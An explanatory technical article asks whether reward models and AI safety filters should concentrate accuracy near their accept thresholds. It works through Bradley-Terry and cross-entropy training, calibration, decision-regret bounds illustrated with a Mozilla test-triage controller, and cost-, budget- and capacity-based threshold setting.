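# Should reward models and safety filters be most accurate near their accept thresholds?

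## Scores, thresholds and average error

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. A safety filter is a classifier that scores a prompt or response for harm and decides whether it passes. In many uses of both, a program compares the score with an accept threshold, the score at which the decision changes from reject to accept.

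Developers use reward models mostly while building a language model, though *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists selecting answers when the model is in use. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N responses to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling draws responses until one scores above a fixed threshold. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

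A safety filter runs while people use the finished product. Alibaba's Qwen team describes a typical one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). It checks both user prompts and model replies for a list of harms, from violence and self-harm to leaked personal data. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) built a filter light enough to rerun after every sentence of a streamed answer. It outputs a single probability of harm, and the answer stops once that probability reaches the threshold.

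### How a reward model gets its scores

Labellers usually compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. They rarely give a response an absolute score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests a polite apology with a reason, while the rejected one tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

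To turn such pairs into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength, and a response's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward score. The chance that a labeller prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$ is then

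$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that each response has a true value, that the labeller perceives it with random noise, and that the labeller prefers the response with the higher perceived value. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the sigmoid $\sigma$.

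Training then searches for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. It does this by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss,

$$L_{BT} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over all pairs in the data. A pair in which the preferred response leads by 3 adds only 0.05 to the sum. A tie adds 0.69, and a pair with the preferred response 3 behind adds 3.05. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for reward models that learn from preference pairs.

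*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built by adding a linear layer that outputs one number to an existing language model with 72 billion parameters, then training it for a single pass over human preference pairs. The paper treats this number as a proxy for quality. The score a reward model gives is called the proxy reward, and the quality it should measure is the true reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only differences, adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero point at which to put a threshold.

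*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) shows that each pair of responses affects the model's weights during training in proportion to $1-\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, the probability the model still gives to the wrong order. Pairs that the model already separates correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect. Bradley-Terry training therefore concentrates on pairs whose scores are close together or in the wrong order, but both scores may be far from any accept threshold.

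### How a safety filter gets its scores

For a safety filter the data are single examples with a label: $y=1$ for harmful, $y=0$ for harmless. The filter outputs a probability of harm $\hat p$, and training minimises the cross-entropy

$$L_{CE} = -\big[\,y \log \hat p + (1-y)\log(1-\hat p)\,\big],$$

averaged over the examples. On a harmful example, an output of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.30. The loss punishes confident mistakes hard, and it has a second virtue, which Roitman illustrates with an email that has a 0.7 chance of being spam. An output of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611. Overconfidence at 0.9 raises the expected loss to 0.764, and hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.693. The true probability is the one output that minimises the expected loss, and statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

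*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) follows the usual order. It first trains a small classifier on labelled image-text pairs by minimising a cross-entropy loss that does not depend on the threshold $\tau$. A separate rule then declares a pair harmful if its predicted probability of harm is at least $\tau$.

Real training sets are large and imperfect. The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million samples, some with human labels and some synthetic, and labelled much of the material by a vote among several of its own language models. Some filters give their verdict as a word, "safe" or "unsafe", but a score still underlies it. *TWGuard* (2026) recovers this score from the probability that the filter assigns to the first word of its answer.

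### From score to decision

A reward model accepts responses that score above its threshold, while a safety filter, which scores harm, accepts those that score below. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for the filters around its Gemini models, shows a response that the filter blocks because it scores 0.954 for dangerous content. Its scores for hate speech, harassment and sexual content are between 0.11 and 0.23, and none of them triggers a block. Customers set the threshold. According to Google's *Safety settings*, "block few" stops only content with a high probability of harm, while "block most" also stops content with a medium or low probability.

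Any such rule can let through a bad or harmful output (a false accept) or block or discard an acceptable one (a false reject). Papers on safety filters usually count harm as the "positive" class, so they call a false reject a false positive and a false accept a false negative. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for filters, a high false-positive rate means that a lot of safe content is blocked, and a high false-negative rate means that unsafe content reaches users.

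Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. By default, *Reflex-Guard* (2026) blocks prompts whose harm probability is at least 0.25. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 blocks more prompts and raises more false alarms, while raising it to 0.50 causes fewer false alarms but may miss more harm. The operating point is the pair of false-accept and false-reject rates that a chosen threshold produces.

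Qwen3Guard's test results show how much the choice of threshold matters. The filter has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. The Qwen team scored both modes by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are right. On one set of test prompts, ToxicChat, the largest version of the filter scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, but on another, Aegis, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Both modes use the same network, so on each test set the difference in score comes only from the threshold.

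A filter's operating point therefore depends on both its threshold and the text it screens. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each of several filters at the threshold where it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary chats. At those thresholds, the off-the-shelf filters wrongly flag between 0% and 4% of XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble dangerous ones, and one fine-tuned version of Qwen3Guard flags 13.7%.

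The ROC curve shows all of a model's operating points by plotting the share of good outputs accepted against the share of bad outputs accepted as the threshold varies. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the strictest threshold accepts nothing, to the top right, where the laxest accepts everything, and a good model's curve bows towards the top left. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports two thresholds for each filter it studies, which are two points on such a curve. The first maximises the sum of the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items passed. The second is set at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the filter catches all of them, however much harmless text it also blocks.

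A ROC curve depends only on the order in which a model ranks outputs, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. The curve therefore doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a filter is well calibrated, about 70% of the outputs to which it gives a 70% probability of harm are harmful. Roitman points out that calibration alone does not make a filter useful, because a spam classifier that outputs the overall share of spam for every email is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two emails apart.

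### Two models and six outputs

Suppose a filter judges six outputs whose true probabilities of being bad are 0.1, 0.2, 0.48, 0.52, 0.8 and 0.9. It accepts an output when its estimate is below 0.5. Two candidate models give the following estimates.

| True probability | Right decision | Model A's estimate | Decision with A | Model B's estimate | Decision with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | accept | 0.14 | accept | 0.30 | accept |
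| 0.20 | accept | 0.24 | accept | 0.40 | accept |
| 0.48 | accept | 0.52 | **reject** | 0.49 | accept |
| 0.52 | reject | 0.48 | **accept** | 0.51 | reject |
| 0.80 | reject | 0.76 | reject | 0.60 | reject |
| 0.90 | reject | 0.86 | reject | 0.70 | reject |

Model A is off by 0.04 on every output. Model B is off by 0.2 on the four outer outputs and by 0.01 on the two inner ones, always towards the middle. Average error gives every output equal weight, whatever its distance from the threshold. It is 0.04 for A and about 0.137 for B, more than three times as much. But B gets every decision right, while A gets two wrong.

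A also does better on cross-entropy, and by a wider margin. Even a perfect model has some expected cross-entropy, because the outcomes are uncertain. A exceeds that minimum by an average of about 0.005 per output and B by about 0.069, roughly fourteen times as much. A developer who compared the two models' loss on a large test set of such outputs would pick A. So would one who checked calibration, since B gives a score of 0.3 to outputs that are bad one time in ten. A developer who compared ROC curves would lean towards B, because B ranks all six outputs in their true order and A swaps the middle pair.

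The example suggests putting more effort into accuracy near the threshold. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) states that, for software agents choosing between actions under uncertainty, an estimate matters only if it changes a decision, and "we should spend precision only near the thresholds". For a reward model or a safety filter, that would mean threshold weighting, which gives errors more weight in training or testing the nearer they are to the threshold. The alternative is even training, which keeps the standard unweighted loss and accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is afterwards, when the threshold is chosen.

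The six outputs are not enough to show which is better. The comparison doesn't include how bad each wrong decision would be, and B's large errors are harmless only because they don't move any score across 0.5. If B had overestimated the second output's probability by 0.35 instead of 0.2, it would have rejected a good output. The example also assumes a threshold fixed in advance and known true probabilities, and developers rarely have either. Google's customers choose their own thresholds, and Qwen3Guard ships with two modes. A training set contains only labels of harmful or harmless, so the developer has to guess which examples lie near the threshold, usually from the scores of a model that is still inaccurate.

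The example was built so that B was accurate in the middle and inaccurate at the edges, but a real model may not show this tradeoff. A neural network learns one set of weights from all its training examples, and it may learn features from the easy ones that it needs for the hard ones. Giving more emphasis in training to examples near the threshold could improve decisions there or only make the other scores worse, depending on the model, the data and the number of labels.

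## Why an error costs nothing unless it crosses a threshold

Vatsa and Eiers support their advice with a short proof about the cost of acting on a wrong probability. Their example comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and runs automated tests on changes to its code. A failed test is either a regression, meaning the change broke something, or an intermittent failure, meaning the test sometimes fails for unrelated reasons. A program called the controller has to decide what to do about the failure without knowing which it is.

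The controller can end the case by marking the failure as intermittent and moving on, backing out the change (removing it from the code), or escalating to a person. The table gives the hours of a developer's time that each option takes, where $b$ is the probability that the failure is a regression.

| Final move | Cost if a regression | Cost if intermittent | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark intermittent | 2 | 0 | $2b$ |
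| Back out | 0 | 1 | $1-b$ |
| Escalate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety filter with human reviewers can likewise accept an output, reject it or send it to a reviewer. A missed regression corresponds to a false accept.

Marking the failure intermittent loses less time than escalating when $2b < 0.25$, or $b < 0.125$. Backing out loses less time than escalating when $1-b < 0.25$, or $b > 0.75$. The controller should escalate between these two values, which are the only thresholds. Marking and backing out lose the same amount of time at $b = 1/3$, but escalating is still better there because it takes 0.25 hours of a person's attention, while either alternative loses 0.67 hours.

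Suppose the controller estimates $b$ at 0.3 when the true probability is 0.5. Both numbers lie between the thresholds, so it correctly escalates, and the error adds no expected loss. Now suppose it makes an error half as large, estimating 0.8 when the truth is 0.7. It backs out the change, which has an expected loss of 0.3 hours, compared with 0.25 for escalating. The regret, which is the expected loss of the chosen decision minus that of the best decision given the true probability, is 0.05 hours, or three minutes.

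### The proposition and its proof

Proposition 3 of Vatsa and Eiers covers any set of final moves and any hidden outcome with two values. The outcome is 1 with true probability $b$ and 0 otherwise. Move $a$ costs $c_{a1}$ in the first case and $c_{a0}$ in the second, so its expected cost is

$$C(a,b) = b\,c_{a1} + (1-b)\,c_{a0},$$

a straight line in $b$ with slope $s_a = c_{a1}-c_{a0}$. A threshold is a probability at which the cheapest move changes. If the controller acts on an estimate $\hat b$ instead of $b$, then

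$$\text{regret} \;\le\; |\hat b - b| \cdot \max_{a,a'} |s_a - s_{a'}|,$$

and the regret is zero unless a threshold lies between $\hat b$ and $b$.

The second half needs almost no proof. If no threshold lies between the two probabilities, the same move is cheapest at both, and the controller picks it. For the first half, let $\hat a$ be the cheapest move at $\hat b$ and $a$ the cheapest at $b$. Write $D(p) = C(\hat a,p) - C(a,p)$ for the extra cost of $\hat a$ over $a$ when the true probability is $p$. Both costs are straight lines in $p$, so $D$ is one too, with slope $s_{\hat a}-s_a$. The regret is its value at $b$:

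$$D(b) = D(\hat b) + (s_{\hat a}-s_a)(b-\hat b).$$

The first term is never positive, because $\hat a$ is the move with the lowest loss at $\hat b$. The second term is at most the size of the error times the largest difference in slope.

In the Mozilla case the slopes are 2 for marking, −1 for backing out and 0 for escalating, so the largest difference is 3. For an estimate of 0.8 and a truth of 0.7, the bound is $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ hours, six times the actual regret. The bound is loose partly because it uses the steepest pair of moves, when the controller only switched between escalating and backing out, whose slopes differ by 1. It also charges for the whole error, when only the distance from the truth to the threshold matters. For an error that crosses one threshold $\tau$, the exact regret is

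$$\text{regret} = \Delta\,|b-\tau|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in slope between the two moves that meet at $\tau$. Here that is $1 \times |0.7-0.75| = 0.05$. An estimate of 0.99 would have cost the same 0.05 hours as an estimate of 0.76, since both lead the controller to back out.

Under the exact formula, the thresholds also differ in importance. At 0.125 the slopes differ by 2, so an error that crosses this threshold causes twice as much regret as one that crosses the other, if the true value is equally far from the threshold. For example, if the controller estimates $b$ as 0.1 when it is really 0.2, it marks a failure as intermittent when it should have escalated it, and the regret is 0.15 hours. When an error crosses both thresholds, the regret is the sum of the two amounts. If the controller estimates $b$ as 0.05 when it is really 0.9, it marks a near-certain regression as intermittent,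 and the regret is 1.7 hours.

For a filter that can only accept or reject, $\Delta$ is the loss from a false accept plus the loss from a false reject. The proposition applies directly to such a filter because its score is a probability. To apply it to a Bradley-Terry reward model, a developer would first have to work out what true quality each score stands for, since those scores are not probabilities.

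### Calibration for the sake of decisions

Vatsa and Eiers describe their proposition as the single-task case of earlier work on decision calibration, which judges probabilities by the decisions people make with them. Zhao, Kim and colleagues introduced the term in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). They imagine a company that sells one model for diagnosing skin diseases to many hospitals, each with its own treatments and loss function. A hospital can use the model's probabilities to choose treatments and to compute the average loss it should expect if those probabilities are right. The model is decision calibrated for a group of hospitals if the computed average loss equals the actual average loss for every hospital's loss function and every hospital's way of choosing treatments.

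A hospital in the group then knows its average loss in advance, and it couldn't lower that loss by adopting the decision rule of another hospital in the group. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) gives similar guarantees for ordinary calibration and calls them "no surprises" and "no regrets". Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only on average over patients, not for each individual patient.

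They tested the idea on photographs of skin lesions, with a neural network that was right about 90% of the time. For a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment, the real loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss. After they recalibrated the network for decisions, the two almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated sets of costs, recalibration made the predicted loss more accurate but lowered the real loss only slightly.

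The small improvement is less surprising because a calibrated model can still give different cases the same score, as the spam classifier in the last section does with every email. Suppose half of Mozilla's failures had a 0.05 chance of being regressions and half had a 0.95 chance, and a controller gave every failure a probability of 0.5. No rule that used only this output could do better than escalating everything, for a loss of 0.25 hours per failure. A controller with the true probabilities would mark the first half and back out the second, for an average loss of 0.075 hours. The difference is a regret of 0.175 hours per failure, which a calibration test would not detect.

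Hu and Wu (2024) give an example close to Proposition 3 in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. A forecaster predicts a 0.4 chance of rain on half of all days and 0.6 on the other half. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the average calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 loses nothing from this error, because correcting the forecasts to 0.2 and 0.8 would not change any of their decisions. Someone who minds getting wet more, and takes an umbrella at 0.3 or above, does lose, because they carry one on the days when the chance of rain is only 0.2.

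Hu and Wu therefore measure a forecaster by the most that any decision maker, with payoffs between 0 and 1, could gain from having the forecasts corrected. They prove that this loss is at most twice the average calibration error and at least its square. A low average error therefore limits the loss at every threshold, though the bound often overstates the loss at any particular one.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) also studies forecasts for people when the forecaster doesn't know how bad each kind of error is for them. It shows that a forecaster who optimises a single standard measure, such as average squared error, can still leave some of those people with high regret. It uses V-shaped scoring rules, each of which corresponds to a single threshold, and every standard scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of them. Proposition 3 assumes one known threshold,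 so it supports concentrating accuracy there only if the threshold stays fixed. A developer whose customers set their own thresholds, as Google's do, is closer to the situation in *U-Calibration*.

### Flips close to the threshold are frequent but cheap

A flip is an error that changes the decision. The closer the true probability is to the threshold, the more easily a small error causes a flip, but the less expected loss the flip adds, as the formula $\Delta\,|b-\tau|$ shows. The advice to "spend precision only near the thresholds" leaves out this second effect. When the true probability is exactly at the threshold, both decisions have the same expected loss, so any estimate is as good as any other.

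In the last section's example of six outputs, wrong decisions near the threshold add few expected mistakes. When either kind of mistake counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.5, $\Delta$ is 2. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses the same measure, written as $|2\eta-1|$ for a true probability $\eta$. Model A made the wrong decision on the outputs with true probabilities 0.48 and 0.52, and each wrong decision adds $2 \times 0.02 = 0.04$ expected mistakes. Even perfect decisions on the six outputs lead to 1.56 expected mistakes, because the outcomes are uncertain. Model B achieves that minimum, and A has 1.64, which is only 5% more even though A decided two of the six outputs wrongly. If B had moved the output at 0.2 up to 0.55, that one wrong decision would have added 0.6 expected mistakes, over seven times as many as A's two combined.

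The same reasoning gives the average regret over a large number of cases. Suppose first that every estimate is too high by a small amount $e$. The decision flips for the cases whose true probability lies less than $e$ below the threshold. Their share of all cases is $f(\tau)\,e$, where $f(\tau)$ is the density of cases at the threshold, meaning the share of cases per unit of probability. Their distances from the threshold range evenly from 0 to $e$, so the average flip costs $\Delta e/2$. Multiplying the share by the average cost gives $\tfrac12 f(\tau)\,\Delta\,e^2$, and estimates that are too low by $e$ give the same result. If the errors are random, with an average of zero and a variance of $v$, then

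$$\text{expected regret} \approx \tfrac12\, f(\tau)\,\Delta\, v.$$

If the errors near the threshold also have a bias, the square of the bias adds to $v$.

Suppose 10,000 outputs have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, giving a density of 1, with $\Delta = 2$ and errors of 0.04 in either direction. About 400 decisions flip, but together they cause only 16 extra mistakes. If better training halves the error to 0.02, about 200 decisions flip and cause 4 extra mistakes. The first halving prevents 12 mistakes, and a second would prevent only 3.

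Hu and Wu use a different argument that also makes the loss scale with the square of the error. In their example, $T$ forecasts fall into $\sqrt T$ groups of equal size, and the forecast in each group is off by $T^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 forecasts, that makes 100 groups, each off by 0.1. Only the groups within 0.1 of the threshold, about a fifth of them, can contribute to the loss, which is at most about 0.04. If the forecasts were off by 0.01 instead, about a fiftieth of the groups could contribute, and the loss would be at most about 0.0004, which is a hundred times smaller for an error ten times smaller.

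The result depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. Audibert and Tsybakov's margin assumption is that the share of cases within a distance $t$ of the threshold is at most a constant times $t^{\alpha}$. With an ordinary density of cases at the threshold, $\alpha$ is 1 and regret shrinks with the square of the typical error, as above. If cases thin out towards the threshold so that $\alpha$ is 2, regret shrinks with the cube. If there is no limit on how many cases lie near the threshold, $\alpha$ is 0, and regret is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to the error. When both kinds of mistake count equally, regret is at most twice the mean absolute error. That bound holds for any model and any distribution of cases, so lowering average error everywhere is a slow but safe way to lower regret. For the six outputs, the bound is 0.08 mistakes per output for model A, whose true regret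 is 0.013, and 0.27 for model B, whose true regret is zero.

Audibert and Tsybakov also apply the margin assumption to plug-in classifiers, which estimate the probability and then apply the threshold. They prove that when the true probability varies smoothly from case to case and few cases lie near the threshold, a plug-in classifier's regret can fall faster than $1/n$ with $n$ training examples. This corrects the impression from earlier results that plug-in classifiers learn more slowly than classifiers trained directly to make few wrong decisions. Their proof concerns the best achievable rate for certain statistical estimators, so it doesn't settle how a developer should train a neural network, but it removes one theoretical argument against training evenly.

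Expected regret is highest for cases near the threshold but not on it. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a case at distance $d$ from the threshold has an expected regret of $\Delta\,d$ times the chance that the error exceeds $d$ in the wrong direction. Expected regret is zero at the threshold, peaks at about $0.75\sigma$, and falls to about 2% of its peak by $3\sigma$. For a filter with typical errors of 0.04, the cases with the highest expected regret lie about 0.03 from the threshold, and those more than 0.12 away have very little. The more accurate the filter, the closer to the threshold these cases lie. This assumes that errors far from the threshold are no larger than those close to it, and that large errors are as rare as a bell curve implies.

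### When every flip costs the same

Some costs do not shrink to zero at the threshold. If each flip costs a fixed amount $K$, however close the case is, the expected regret is $K$ times the share of decisions that flip:

$$\text{expected regret} \approx K\, f(\tau)\, \mathbb{E}|\hat b - b|.$$

If every flipped decision causes the same loss, the expected loss grows with the mean absolute error near the threshold rather than with its square. In the example with 10,000 outputs, reducing the error from 0.04 to 0.02 prevents 200 flips, and the next halving prevents another 100. Further precision near the threshold therefore stays worthwhile for much longer than it does when the loss grows with the square. The loss would be fixed if, for instance, a contract set the same penalty for each decision that differed from a reference decision. A developer who counts wrong decisions in a test, regardless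 of how wrong each one is, also treats them as equally bad.

It also arises for decision makers who dislike risk. Proposition 3 compares expected costs, which suits someone who cares only about the average over many cases. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) contrast this with an agent who maximises the result it can count on with a given probability, say 90%. With the Mozilla costs, that agent would mark a failure intermittent only if $b$ is at most 0.1, back out a change only if $b$ is at least 0.9, and escalate otherwise. If the true probability is 0.89 but the estimate is 0.91, the agent backs out the change, and the cost it can be 90% sure of not exceeding rises from 0.25 hours to 1 hour. The same 0.75-hour jump would occur if the true probability were 0.8999. Someone who runs a filter against rare and severe harms may reason this way,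 and for them a flip right beside the threshold is as bad as one further out.

### What happened at Mozilla

Vatsa and Eiers used Mozilla's records to test their controller. They sampled 5,000 staff-labelled failures from a total of 223,699 over 120 days, then fitted the controller on an earlier period and tested it on 1,173 failures from a later one. Besides the three final moves, the controller could rerun the failed test or pay for a language model to read its error messages. They priced a developer's hour at $64.44 and added the cost of computer time.

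In a validation set of 198 failures, the controller backs out changes for the 71 in its most confident group. Of these, 51 (72%) were regressions, but backing out saves money only when the probability of a regression is above 75%. Using training data to calibrate the weight that the controller gives each piece of evidence reduced the cost from $16.18 to $14.16 per failure on the 169 test failures with known results for every rerun.

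This fits the proposition, but the sample is small. A 95% confidence interval for 51 out of 71 runs from about 0.60 to 0.81, so the true share of regressions in that group may well be above 0.75. With three more regressions among the 71, the observed share would have been above 0.75 too. It is also hard to explain the size of the saving by this group alone. If the true rate is 72%, backing out a change in the group loses 0.28 hours instead of 0.25, a regret of about two minutes, or $2.04. The group makes up 36% of the validation failures, so correcting it would save roughly $0.73 per failure overall, but the measured saving was $2.02. Calibration changed how the controller weighed all its evidence, so it may also have improved decisions at the lower threshold or about when to rerun a test, and some of the saving may be chance.

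On the same 169 failures, a simple rule that reruns the test once and then escalates cost $13.23 per failure. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, cost the same when Vatsa and Eiers gave it the same prices and probabilities as the controller. The simple rule averaged less than the calibrated controller, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from $1.32 in the controller's favour to $3.22 against it, so either could be cheaper. At these prices, escalating every failure without examining it would have cost $16.11 per failure, slightly less than the controller cost before calibration.

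The 169 failures are not a random sample either. Mozilla had rerun each of them at least twice, and the staff who labelled them may have relied on the results. To score all 1,173 test failures, Vatsa and Eiers simulated the missing reruns, and in these simulations the benefit of calibration mostly disappeared. The uncalibrated controller was cheaper than the calibrated one in three of their four simulators, in one case costing $7.85 per failure instead of $8.70. They point out that a simulator can favour a controller that shares its assumptions, as one of these did, but two of the three simulators where the uncalibrated controller was cheaper shared no controller's model.

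Even a clear saving would support only part of the advice. It would show that better probabilities can lead to better decisions, which few people doubt. The Mozilla experiment did not test whether precision belongs near the thresholds. That would require comparing a controller calibrated only near the thresholds with one calibrated equally well everywhere, using the same amount of data for each.

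### Moves that buy information

Proposition 3 covers only moves that end the case. A rerun adds a small loss and leaves the decision open, and allowing reruns changes which errors matter. Suppose, for simplicity, that a rerun always revealed the truth and added a loss equivalent to 0.1 hours. The controller could then rerun any test and make the right choice afterwards, for a total loss of 0.1 hours. It would never escalate, and the thresholds would move to 0.05 and 0.9. An estimate of 0.8 for a true 0.7 would become harmless, because the controller would rerun the test at either value. An estimate of 0.04 for a true 0.1, previously harmless, would now lead it to mark a failure that it should have rerun, with a regret of 0.1 hours.

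Real reruns are less informative, since an intermittent failure can recur. The proof still works for a fixed plan, such as rerunning once, then backing out the change if the test fails again or marking the failure intermittent if it passes. If the developer knows how often reruns of each kind of failure pass, the plan's expected cost is again a straight line in $b$. Each plan adds a line and perhaps a threshold, and its pass rates are further estimates that can be wrong. Similarly, a safety filter could run a slower, more accurate model on an unclear output, or ask the user what they intend.

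Ignoring these moves raised costs at Mozilla. Vatsa and Eiers also ran QMDP, a standard approximation that assumes all uncertainty will vanish after the next step and so never pays for information. It cost $16.49 per failure, compared with $14.16 for the controller that planned its reruns.

The proposition also assumes the costs are known and equal for every case. A missed regression does more harm in a payment system than in a colour menu, and some false accepts are far worse than others, so each would need its own threshold. A wrong threshold can matter much more than a slightly miscalibrated probability. A third version of the controller treated the more likely label as certain, which amounts to replacing both thresholds with a single one at 0.5. It used the same probabilities and costs as QMDP and, like QMDP, bought no information. It cost $32.79 per failure, $16.30 more than QMDP, a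 difference about eight times what calibration saved.

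## Finding the accept threshold

A developer who wants accuracy near the threshold must first check whether the decision has one. A filter that blocks prompts does, and so does a program that keeps only high-scoring responses as training data. Best-of-N has no fixed threshold because it picks whichever response scores highest, and reinforcement learning mostly uses the score directly, without turning it into a yes or no. Where a threshold exists, developers can set it based on how harmful wrong accepts and wrong rejections are, how many mistakes they permit, or how many flagged cases can be handled.

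### Thresholds from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that an output is acceptable, $C_{FA}$ the cost of a false accept and $C_{FR}$ the cost of a false reject. Accepting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$, and rejecting has one of $p\,C_{FR}$. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lower expected cost. Here that means accepting when

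$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{FR}}.$$

The threshold depends only on how bad a false accept is relative to a false reject. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and if a false accept is 19 times as bad, it is 0.95. A filter that scores harm would then block anything with a probability of harm above 0.05. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the same formula for a language model that can decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 19 and declining earns nothing, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.95.

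As *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, the formula needs calibrated probabilities. Scores that only rank cases correctly are not enough. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes an alternative, which is to try many thresholds on labelled validation data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. In *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), a threshold found from data had a lower cost than the theoretical one. The paper varied the cost of flagging a good edit from 1 to 50 times the cost of missing vandalism. At 30 times, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.97, but above 30 times the best threshold in the data was 1, because the classifier was too inaccurate to be worth using.

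Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also searched for thresholds on validation data. Their filters detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and most are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the share of ordinary harmless prompts flagged and 5 on the share of attacks missed. Because these weights apply to rates and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, one missed attack counts for more than one false reject, despite the smaller weight. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Flagging 1% of harmless prompts then means about 100 false rejects per 10,000 prompts, while missing 10% of attacks means an average of 0.1 false accepts. These add equally to the weighted average, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000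 false rejects. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count as much as about 100 false rejects.

*Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms with Risk Aversion* shows that risk aversion can make the best threshold stricter or looser, depending on the cost ratio and the share of positive cases.

### Thresholds from a budget or from capacity

A developer who can't quantify the harm of a harmful answer may still know what share of harmless prompts the filter can acceptably block. If the limit is 0.5%, the developer scores a large sample of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that 0.5% of them score above it. This is the lowest threshold the limit allows, so it catches the most harm. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies it to a model that answers questions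 about images, setting the threshold for withholding an answer by how many correct answers the model may withhold.

According to the paper, a threshold that meets the budget on the calibration data won't necessarily meet it on new data. Chance alone can make a large difference. If the developer uses 1,000 harmless prompts to set the threshold for a 1% budget, 10 of them score at or above it, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000 prompts, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

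A change in traffic can matter far more. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flag 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which is much harder. A company with many chemists among its customers couldn't rely on the far lower rates for everyday queries. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original filters raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, and their successors wrongly refused 0.05% in a month of real use.

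When a team can review only a limited number of cases, the threshold is the score of the last case it has room for. A team that can read 600 prompts a day reads the 600 with the highest harm scores, so its threshold is the 600th-highest score. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) adds such a limit to Elkan's cost-based approach. Costs still matter when the team has time to spare, because some prompts are so unlikely to be harmful that reading them isn't worth the effort.

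The following example shows how each kind of threshold moves. On one day a filter scores 100,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones.

| Harm score | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 100 | 500 | 83% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 400 | 200 | 33% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2,500 | 80 | 3% |
| Below 0.6 | 96,000 | 120 | 0.1% |

If a false accept is 19 times as bad as a false reject, the filter should block every band in which more than 5% of prompts are harmful, so the threshold is 0.7. If false rejects are instead limited to 0.5%, which allows 500 of them, the threshold is 0.8. If a team reads 600 prompts and all others pass, the threshold is 0.9.

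| Source of the threshold | Threshold | If harmful prompts quadruple | If the requirement changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accept 19 times as bad | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 if 40 times as bad |
| Budget of 0.5% false rejects | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 if the budget is 1.5% |
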